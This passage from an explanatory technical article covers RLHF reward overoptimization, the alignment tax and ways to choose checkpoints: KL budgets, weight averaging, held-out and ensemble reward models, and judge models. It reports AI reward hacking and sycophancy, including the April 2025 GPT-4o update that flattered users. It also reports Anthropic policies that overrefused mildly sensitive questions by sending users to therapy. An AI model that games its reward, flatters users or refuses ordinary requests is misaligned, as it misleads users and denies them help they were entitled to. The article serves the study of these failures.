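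This explanation fits the loss of French. It also suggests why distance can predict forgetting across many runs but fail to predict it when someone trains the model to keep that distance small. A high learning rate or a long run probably moves the policy on both old and new prompts, so distance on one predicts distance on the other. A KL penalty reduces only the distance on new prompts, and the distance on old prompts may stay large. Distance on new prompts can then become a poor measure of forgetting, just as a proxy reward can become a poor measure of quality when a policy is optimized against it.

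The direction of the divergence matters less, at least in the small network, where both directions predicted forgetting almost equally well. The two directions differ when a policy nearly stops doing something the starting model did. The usual RLHF distance, KL(policy ‖ starting model), barely increases in that case. KL(starting model ‖ policy) would be a better warning of that kind of loss, but OpenAI's reading tests can't show whether the loss occurred.

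The weight of a penalty is also different from the policy's final distance from the starting model. OpenAI varied the weight, β, and compared benchmark scores, so the sweep shows that a heavy penalty failed to prevent forgetting, but not that policies close to the starting model forgot. Plotting the scores against measured KL distance would test this more directly.

A similar caution about coefficients applies to supervised training. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on long solutions to math problems. In one version they added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.5, and in another they used PPO's clipping. The table shows average scores on seven tests outside mathematics.

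| Model | Before training | Supervised | With KL penalty | With clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 59.9 | 57.9 | 57.4 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 52.7 | 50.5 | 49.3 | 59.3 |

The penalty did not help on either average, but clipping did, and it improved mathematics only about 1 point less than plain supervised training did. Zhu and colleagues selected each checkpoint by its math scores, so the models may have been at quite different KL distances from the starting model.

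The answer also depends on which skills the benchmarks test. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* followed a 3-billion-parameter model through training and found that translation and reading comprehension fell as the reward rose, while common sense improved before it declined, so no single distance can predict the direction of all three changes. Some apparent forgetting is also a change in the format of the model's answers. In Zhu's experiments, Llama's score for following precise instructions fell from 78 to 33 after plain supervised training. A model that has learned to write long solutions could fail such a test just by writing too much.

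Shenfeld and colleagues tried to avoid the format problem by comparing how models internally represent random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the paragraphs have the same neighbours as in the starting model, a model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94, and one trained with supervised learning to similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. This suggests that the difference between the two methods isn't only one of style, but it doesn't show how much of InstructGPT's loss came from something other than style.

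The choice of prompts therefore looks like the best explanation of the conflict, though the missing KL measurements make this less certain. An engineer who wants to use distance as a warning of forgetting should measure it on prompts that exercise the skills worth keeping. Those prompts can usually be used for replay too.

### Do larger models lose less?

Anthropic's 2022 study found an alignment tax in small models but mostly gains in models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Among the InstructGPT models, however, the largest lost the most performance. Newer experiments don't show a size at which the tax disappears.

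Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their supervised chemistry training with Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better general skills, but models of every size lost a substantial part of those skills in reaching high accuracy in chemistry. These runs used supervised training and Anthropic's used RLHF, so they don't directly test Anthropic's result.

The reinforcement learning results also show no clear size threshold. Chen and colleagues saw little forgetting in models from 1 to 8 billion parameters, so small models don't necessarily have a noticeable alignment tax. Luo and colleagues saw forgetting at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on their harder sequence of tasks. These experiments suggest that the tasks and the training method matter more than size within this range. None of them used RLHF with a learned reward model or reached the 52 billion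 parameters of Anthropic's largest model, so Anthropic's finding about large models remains largely unchecked.

### Setting the trade after training

The KL penalty, the learning rate and the length of training all have to be chosen before or during a run. Weight averaging sets the balance afterwards. With θ₀ for the model's weights before RLHF and θ₁ for its weights after, the averaged model has weights

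θ = (1 − λ)·θ₀ + λ·θ₁

where λ runs from 0 (the old model) to 1 (the new one). An engineer can try many values of λ without any further training.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* compares this with other remedies on OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Most runs used rejection sampling, in which the policy generates 32 responses to each prompt and trains on the one with the highest reward. The researchers plotted reward against scores for reading comprehension, common sense and French translation. They took checkpoints after two, four, six and eight of the ten rounds to test early stopping, and varied λ to test averaging.

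Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping and penalties on changes in the weights. In separate PPO runs with β at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, a larger KL penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging kept more skill at the same reward. Replaying pretraining text did better than averaging on reading comprehension and worse on the other two. The largest replay set had 1.6 billion tokens, four times as much text as the RLHF data but only about a thousandth of OpenLLaMA's pretraining text.

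The reward in these curves comes from a reward model, so a point with high reward and good benchmark scores could still be overoptimized. The comparison measures the alignment tax well but provides little evidence about gold reward.

Early stopping and averaging both return a policy partway between the old model and the new one, but random drift in the weights may explain why averaging does better. The researchers did not test this explanation. Stopping halfway through a run halves the steady movement towards higher reward but leaves 71% of the random movement, which grows with the square root of the number of steps. Averaging with λ = 0.5 halves both kinds of movement. If the damage grows with the square of the random movement, early stopping leaves half of the damage and averaging leaves a quarter.

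The researchers suggest that a language model's early layers handle basic tasks, such as representing words, that help with both translating and giving pleasing answers. Averaging these layers from two models might combine useful features from each. In support of this, averaging only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores.

They therefore divided the model into three blocks of layers and chose a separate λ for each, keeping the average λ fixed. On Zephyr-7B-β, an open model trained with DPO, the method raised the win rate against GPT-4's answers from 8.1% to 9.3%, reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The improvements on a second Zephyr model were smaller.

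They recommend an average λ of 0.2, which they report reduces the tax without lowering alignment performance. This is puzzling because, by their formula, a λ of 0.2 keeps only a fifth of the change RLHF made to the weights. If reward rose in proportion to that change, four fifths of the gain would disappear. Reward may rise steeply near the pre-RLHF model, or 0.2 may have been meant as that model's share. Trying several values takes little compute and is safer than copying the number.

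Evidence from later work is limited. Wolf's 2025 experiments also blended old and new weights, but used the blend as a starting point for the next round of RLHF rather than to set the final trade-off.

### Comparing alignment methods fairly

A fair comparison of the alignment tax has to hold something else equal, because any method will show little tax if it barely changes the model. Shenfeld and colleagues compare old skills at equal accuracy on the new task. In the plots in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, rejection sampling consistently did better than DPO at equal reward. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is not quite fair either, because DPO never optimizes that reward directly. Neither comparison holds KL distance equal.

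Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, cover more methods with fewer controls. They applied six methods to three small instruction-tuned models, then used GPT-5.4-mini to grade the models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that includes writing, mathematics and coding. Besides methods mentioned earlier, they tested KTO, which learns from answers individually labelled good or bad rather than from pairs, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised training and has no reference policy.

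| Method | SmolLM3, 3 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

Apart from ORPO, the methods barely changed the average scores, but some category scores changed more. For example, SmolLM3's coding score fell from 4.75 to between 3.70 and 4.10 with every method except SimPO. Each model had only 80 graded turns across eight categories, so some of these differences could be chance.

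These scores compare finished models that were not matched for KL distance or reward. ORPO's collapse on Llama might come from the method or from an unsuitable learning rate or training length. The small changes elsewhere may mean that a method preserves skills well, or that training did not move the model far enough to damage them.

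## How is a checkpoint chosen when the proxy reward keeps rising?

A training run saves copies of the policy as it goes, and an engineer has to pick one of these checkpoints to release. The engineer can't choose by training reward, because it keeps rising after the gold reward has peaked, and the last and most overoptimized checkpoint scores highest. Scoring the checkpoints on new prompts with the same reward model doesn't help, because the fault lies in the reward, and an overoptimized policy earns more of it on new prompts too. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones.

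The engineer therefore needs another measure. The table shows an invented run with five checkpoints. The held-out score comes from a second reward model that was not used to train the policy. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model prefers the checkpoint's answer to a reference answer from a fixed set. The supervised model at the start of the run scored 70 on the reading test.

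| Checkpoint | Proxy reward | KL distance (nats) | Held-out score | Win rate (%) | Reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 5 | 2.2 | 46 | 70 |
| B | 4.9 | 20 | 3.1 | 51 | 68 |
| C | 7.4 | 45 | 3.4 | 53 | 66 |
| D | 9.8 | 80 | 3.2 | 55 | 63 |
| E | 12.3 | 125 | 2.6 | 52 | 59 |

Selecting by proxy reward would give checkpoint E, by the judge D, by the held-out reward model C, and by the reading test A. An engineer with a budget of 25 nats would choose B, the furthest checkpoint within it. Suppose the gold reward, which can't be observed in a real run, follows the earlier illustrative curve with a = 1 and b = 0.4. The gold rewards for A to E are then 1.52, 1.79, 1.60, 1.11 and 0.38, so B is the best checkpoint.

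### Asking people

The most direct substitute for the proxy reward is to have people compare answers from different checkpoints. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers compare checkpoints from several points in a run, then converted their choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The gap between two checkpoints' scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other.

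The difference between two snapshots' reward model scores also predicts how often people should prefer one to the other. If a later snapshot scores two points higher, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. If they prefer it only 65% of the time, the reward model has overstated the improvement. In Anthropic's runs, crowdworkers judged the policies much improved, but the Elo scores did not match the reward model's predictions.

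OpenAI chose InstructGPT's supervised models by their reward-model score on held-out prompts. The models' loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass over the data, but more passes still raised both the reward-model score and the human ratings. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward-model score predicted people's preferences better than the loss did. They also trained a comparison model on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks. Its reward levelled off after about 400,000 examples, and they chose the checkpoint with the highest score, at 896,000 examples.

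The reward model was a reasonable guide there because supervised training never optimized its score, so those models could not have learned to exploit its errors. Picking the best of a few candidates also exploits a reward model far less than thousands of PPO updates do. After PPO, the same score would have been a poor guide, so the team picked the final policies by human ratings. They also used human evaluation to choose the batch size, testing five values from 64 to 1,024 and settling on 512.

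Training length received less attention. The team trained models of every size for 256,000 episodes. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model for longer did not help, but a larger policy might have peaked at a different point. They also kept a running average of the weights with a decay of 0.992, which blends roughly the last 125 updates. This makes a checkpoint depend less on the random effects of its last few batches.

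Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so few teams can afford them for every checkpoint. The comparisons in Stiennon et al. took thousands of hours. Ratings also depend on what the raters look for. OpenAI told its labelers to prioritize helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Ratings made under these two sets of instructions could favour different checkpoints.

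People can also prefer a model for superficial reasons. In April 2025, Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. According to Lambert, this was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for the site's voters, with long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The released version later ranked far lower.

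### A reward model kept out of training

To check a policy with fewer resources, Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one model and used the other only to score it. They repeated this with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and scored each policy with held-out reward models of all seven sizes. The KL coefficient was 0.001, which subtracts only 0.1 points from the reward at a KL divergence of 100 nats, so the penalty did little to stop the policies from exploiting the reward model.

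The training and held-out reward models gave closely matching scores early in training. In the main example, the training reward model began to score the policy higher than the held-out one did after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter reward model.

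The point where the two scores diverge is usually too early to stop. A gap means some of the proxy's gain isn't real, but the rest may still be. In the invented run, the gap is already 1.8 points at checkpoint B, which has the highest gold reward. The peak of the held-out score is a better place to stop, though it may come too late.

Each reward model's score can be treated as true quality plus two errors, one that both models share and one of its own. The policy learns to exploit both errors in the training model. The held-out model doesn't have the training model's own error, so its score reveals when the policy exploits that error, but it does reward exploiting the shared one. If labelers in both halves of the data favoured long answers, both models will reward padding, and the held-out score can keep rising while quality falls. This is why the held-out score in the invented run peaks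 at C rather than B. Bai and colleagues also warned that the two models' failures may be correlated.

One of their examples shows what a shared error might look like. The researchers wrote two answers to a question about American elections. One was an admission of not knowing, with a suggestion to search the web. The other was an authoritative-sounding but false claim that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of their votes. The real numbers are 538 and 270. The reward models scored the false answer much higher. Their training data contained only model-written answers, and a second reward model trained on the same kind of data would probably make the same mistake.

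Held-out models also become less accurate as policies improve. Later in their project, Bai and colleagues collected comparisons of answers from successively better models. Their final reward model predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices between answers from the earliest models, 70% between answers that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% between answers from policies trained with RLHF. Good answers are harder to tell apart, which makes it harder to choose among late checkpoints.

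Splitting the data halves the number of comparisons each reward model learns from. If achievable quality grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number, as Aouad and colleagues propose, going from 100,000 comparisons to 50,000 lowers quality by only about 3%. The held-out model stays useful only while nobody optimizes against it. Adding its score to the reward would make it part of the proxy, and tuning dozens of runs to raise its score would do the same more slowly.

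An average score across all prompts can also hide the problem. Anthropic trained its assistant to be helpful and harmless, and at one stage many policies overreacted to any mildly sensitive question, for example by telling users who expressed displeasure to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues scored the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts separately and concluded that the policy had been optimized too much for harmlessness and probably not enough for helpfulness. No checkpoint from such a run is the best for both. They partly fixed this by changing the training run to include a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

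### Disagreement within an ensemble

An engineer with several reward models can also check how much their scores differ. Models trained on the same comparisons should give similar scores to answers that resemble the training data, but their scores may differ on unfamiliar answers. A growing difference therefore suggests that the policy is producing answers that none of the models can score reliably.

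In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They repeated Gao's design with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They combined the five scores in three ways, by taking the average, by taking the lowest score, and by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

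average score − λ · (variance of the scores)

Suppose the five models give one answer scores of about 2 and another answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7. The averages are 2.0 and 2.2, so a policy that maximizes the average learns to write the second answer, which one model has scored too high. Taking the lowest score instead gives the second answer 1. Subtracting its variance of 5.76, multiplied by a λ of 0.5, from its average gives −0.68. Both cautious methods therefore rank the first answer higher.

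In best-of-n sampling, neither cautious method overoptimized, while the average did when the labels were noisy. In PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) eliminated it with no noticeable loss of quality. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a penalty of β = 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward. Ensembles of four and five models worked about equally well, and an ensemble of three did noticeably worse.

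When PPO maximized the ensemble's average score in these experiments, the variance between the models nearly tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times, from a higher starting point, with noisy ones. Rising variance could therefore serve as a warning, though the right threshold would depend on how noisy the labels are. The experiments used ensembles to train policies, so they don't directly test whether variance can identify the best checkpoint.

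With noisy labels and a penalty on disagreement, the variance rose by only about 20%. The cautious methods still overoptimized somewhat without a KL penalty, so part of the exploitation probably caused little disagreement between the models. All five started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same labels. If those labels favour length, all five will give padded answers similarly high scores.

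Later work is less favorable to ensembles. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) cites the extra memory and computing time they need as a reason to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. The reward models that Coste and colleagues used in most experiments had only 44 million parameters, so running five of them took little memory or computing time, but five copies of a very large reward model would take a lot. In Wolf's repeated rounds of RLHF, combining reward models did not help with the smaller proxies.

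### Stopping at a chosen KL distance

A KL budget is the criterion that needs the least extra computation, because training already computes the probabilities it uses. The engineer picks a maximum KL distance and takes the last checkpoint within it. But the distance at which gold reward peaks depends exponentially on the quality of the reward model, so a budget that suited one project can be far too large or too small for the next.

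A published KL budget is safe to reuse only with the same estimator, because different estimators can give different values for the same policy. Coste and colleagues averaged half the *square* of each sample's log-ratio, instead of the log-ratio itself, so that the estimate could never be negative. For the two serendipity sentences in the first section, where the true KL distance is 0.37 nats, that formula gives 0.28. The mismatch is much worse for large log-ratios. For example, the formula turns a long response's total log-ratio of 20 nats into 200.

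*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the growth of KL to end bad runs early. Its method searches for good values of the learning rate, the KL coefficient and other settings, mostly by training a small model of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters in place of the large one. It ends a trial if, for five steps in a row, the KL divergence grows by more than 15% per step (enough to double it), the training reward falls by more than 10% per step, or the training reward stays at zero.

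On the GSM8K math problems, the full method brought a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 88.2% accuracy within 48 hours of search. Without the rules for ending trials, the same amount of search reached 86.4%, because some of the time went to hopeless settings. The learning rate mattered most, while varying the KL coefficient between 0.0005 and 0.005 made little difference.

The KL rule detects runs that become unstable, which is a different problem from overoptimization. If KL distance grows with the square of the number of steps, as it did in Gao's runs, it rises by only 2% from step 100 to step 101, and the percentage keeps shrinking. The rule would therefore never end the run, however far past the peak it went. In the first dozen steps, the same healthy run would exceed the rule's 15% limit simply because KL started from zero, so the rule needs some allowance for early steps. Chen and colleagues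 tested the rule on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with checkable answers, and they note that open-ended writing may behave differently.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

None of these criteria guarantees that the true reward hasn't already started to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) derives a criterion that does guarantee this, if the engineer knows how wrong the proxy could be.

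Their setting is an agent that moves between a finite number of situations, such as squares on a grid. They describe a policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Each policy is a point in a space, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in its list. A reward corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy earns more of that reward by moving in that direction. The angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two differ. At 0° the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, while at 90° a step straight along the proxy's direction does not increase the true reward.

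When the angle between the two rewards is below 90°, training at first moves straight along the proxy's direction and raises both. Action frequencies can't fall below zero, so when the policy stops taking some action altogether, it reaches an edge of the space and has to turn to follow it. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, and after one of these turns the true reward may start to fall.

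The stopping rule follows from the angles. Let φ be the angle between the policy's current step and the proxy's direction. The proxy reward per unit of distance is then cos φ times its largest possible value. The true direction may lie up to θ away from the proxy's, so in the worst case the angle between the step and the true direction is φ + θ. The true reward can fall only if this exceeds 90°, which is the same as

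cos φ < sin θ

Training should therefore stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum, where θ is the largest angle by which the true reward may differ from the proxy. This threshold is 17% of the maximum for 10°, 50% for 30°, and 87% for 60°, so a larger θ means stopping earlier.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule on grids, trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states, using about 30,000 combinations of settings and rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of these combinations without the rule, and never fell with it.

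To be this safe, the rule gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as *any* true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even though most of the others would still rise. The loss was smaller when θ was small, that is, when the proxy was already good.

The guarantee also depends on the engineer's assumed upper limit for θ. If the true angle is larger, the policy may in the worst case overoptimize as badly as one with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from expert judgments of the true reward, but an engineer with enough of these judgments could use them to compare checkpoints directly.

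The rule is also hard to apply to language models. If a whole response counts as one action, the list needs an entry for every possible response to every prompt, and samples can't give a precise estimate of the distance between two such lists. Nobody has shown that the rule works for RLHF. It is most relevant where avoiding a decline matters more than getting the best result and the environment is small enough to describe completely.

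### Judge models and skill benchmarks

A judge model costs much less than human raters and can compare every checkpoint with the same reference answers. *Gradient Regularization*, for example, used win rate to decide when to stop each run. But judge models have biases, the best known being a preference for longer answers. Lambert recalls a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 that seemed to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark scored by a judge model, though such results did not hold up in real use. AlpacaEval and another benchmark, WildBench, later added corrections for length.

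A judge is least informative when it makes the same errors as the reward model, which may happen when one model supplies both the preference labels and the win rates. A bias toward padding could then raise both the reward and the win rate, so the win rate would not reveal the damage. Using a judge from a different developer may help, although different models can still share a bias toward long answers. In the invented run, the judge's win rate peaks at D, when the gold reward has already lost more than a third of its gain. Correcting the win rates for length might well move the peak earlier.

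A model can't easily raise its score on skill benchmarks, such as mathematics and coding tests, by writing longer or more flattering answers. But these benchmarks measure the alignment tax and give little information about whether people like the answers. In the invented run, ranking checkpoints by the reading test would select A or the supervised model, which have the same score. A benchmark works better as a minimum requirement. An engineer who accepts a loss of at most 2 points can reject C, D and E before asking anyone to rate them.

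In 2025, the developers of the open model Olmo 3 had to choose between checkpoints with different strengths. According to Lambert, some checkpoints scored best on chat benchmarks graded by a judge model, but the developers released another that did better in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Which of these strengths matters more depends on what the model is for, so developers can't use a statistical method to decide.

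### How much of the winner's lead is luck

All these scores come from samples, and choosing the highest one favours checkpoints that were lucky. With n comparisons and a true win rate p, the standard error of a measured win rate is

√( p(1 − p)/n )

A win rate near 50% measured on 500 comparisons has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate looks about 3.4 points better than it is, which an engineer could easily mistake for progress.

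If the checkpoints do differ, part of the winner's lead over the mean is real, and how much depends on the true spread compared with the noise. On average, half of the lead is real if the true standard deviation is 2.2 points, equal to the standard error, but only a sixth is real if the true standard deviation is 1 point.

The errors are rarely independent. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, and if they all answer the same 500 prompts, an easy set of prompts raises all of their win rates together. This makes the ranking more reliable than the calculation suggests, but not the absolute win rates.

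The remedy is to test the winner again on fresh prompts and report only the second result. With 500 comparisons, that result still has a standard error of 2.2 points, but selection no longer biases it upwards. An engineer can also split the comparisons into two stages. Giving ten checkpoints 500 comparisons each takes 5,000 in all. The same 5,000 could instead cover 200 comparisons per checkpoint, followed by 1,000 on fresh prompts for each of the best three. If those three are equally good, the winner of the second stage looks only about 1.3 points better than it is. Fresh prompts do not correct the judge's own bias, so a judge that favours long answers will favour them again.

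In the invented run, checkpoint D beats checkpoint B by 4 points. With 500 independent comparisons for each, the standard error of that difference is 3.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Measuring a 3-point difference with a standard error of 1.5 points would take about 2,200 comparisons per checkpoint.

When several checkpoints score too similarly to rank, the earliest is usually the safest choice. The gold curve is flat near its peak, so stopping somewhat early loses little quality, and a policy that has moved less from its starting point has usually forgotten less. Here that choice is B, which trails C by 2 points on win rate and 0.3 points on the held-out score but leads it by 2 points in reading. If the budget allows some human ratings, the best use for them is to compare B directly with A and C on prompts not used in the earlier tests.

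### GPT-4o in April 2025

A policy can pass several of these checks and still be a bad choice, as happened with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic, so that it validated almost anything a user said. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI withdrew the update on 28 April and published an account of the failure, which Lambert summarizes in his lecture.

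The update had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and this signal overpowered the main rewards during reinforcement learning. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning always pushes hardest on whichever objective is easiest to raise, and agreeing with people is probably an easy way to earn a thumbs-up.

OpenAI's pre-release benchmarks looked good, and users in A/B tests preferred the new model to the old one. The only warning came from expert testers, who said that the model "felt off". OpenAI had no pre-deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so it had no score to back up the testers' impression, and it released the update anyway.

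The A/B test probably missed the flattery for the same reason that a held-out reward model misses an error it shares with the proxy. The new reward came from users' approval of single answers, and the A/B test measured something close to that. A larger test would have made the preference for the new model more certain without revealing the flattery. The expert testers judged something else, and theirs was the only check that the training signal had not already shaped.
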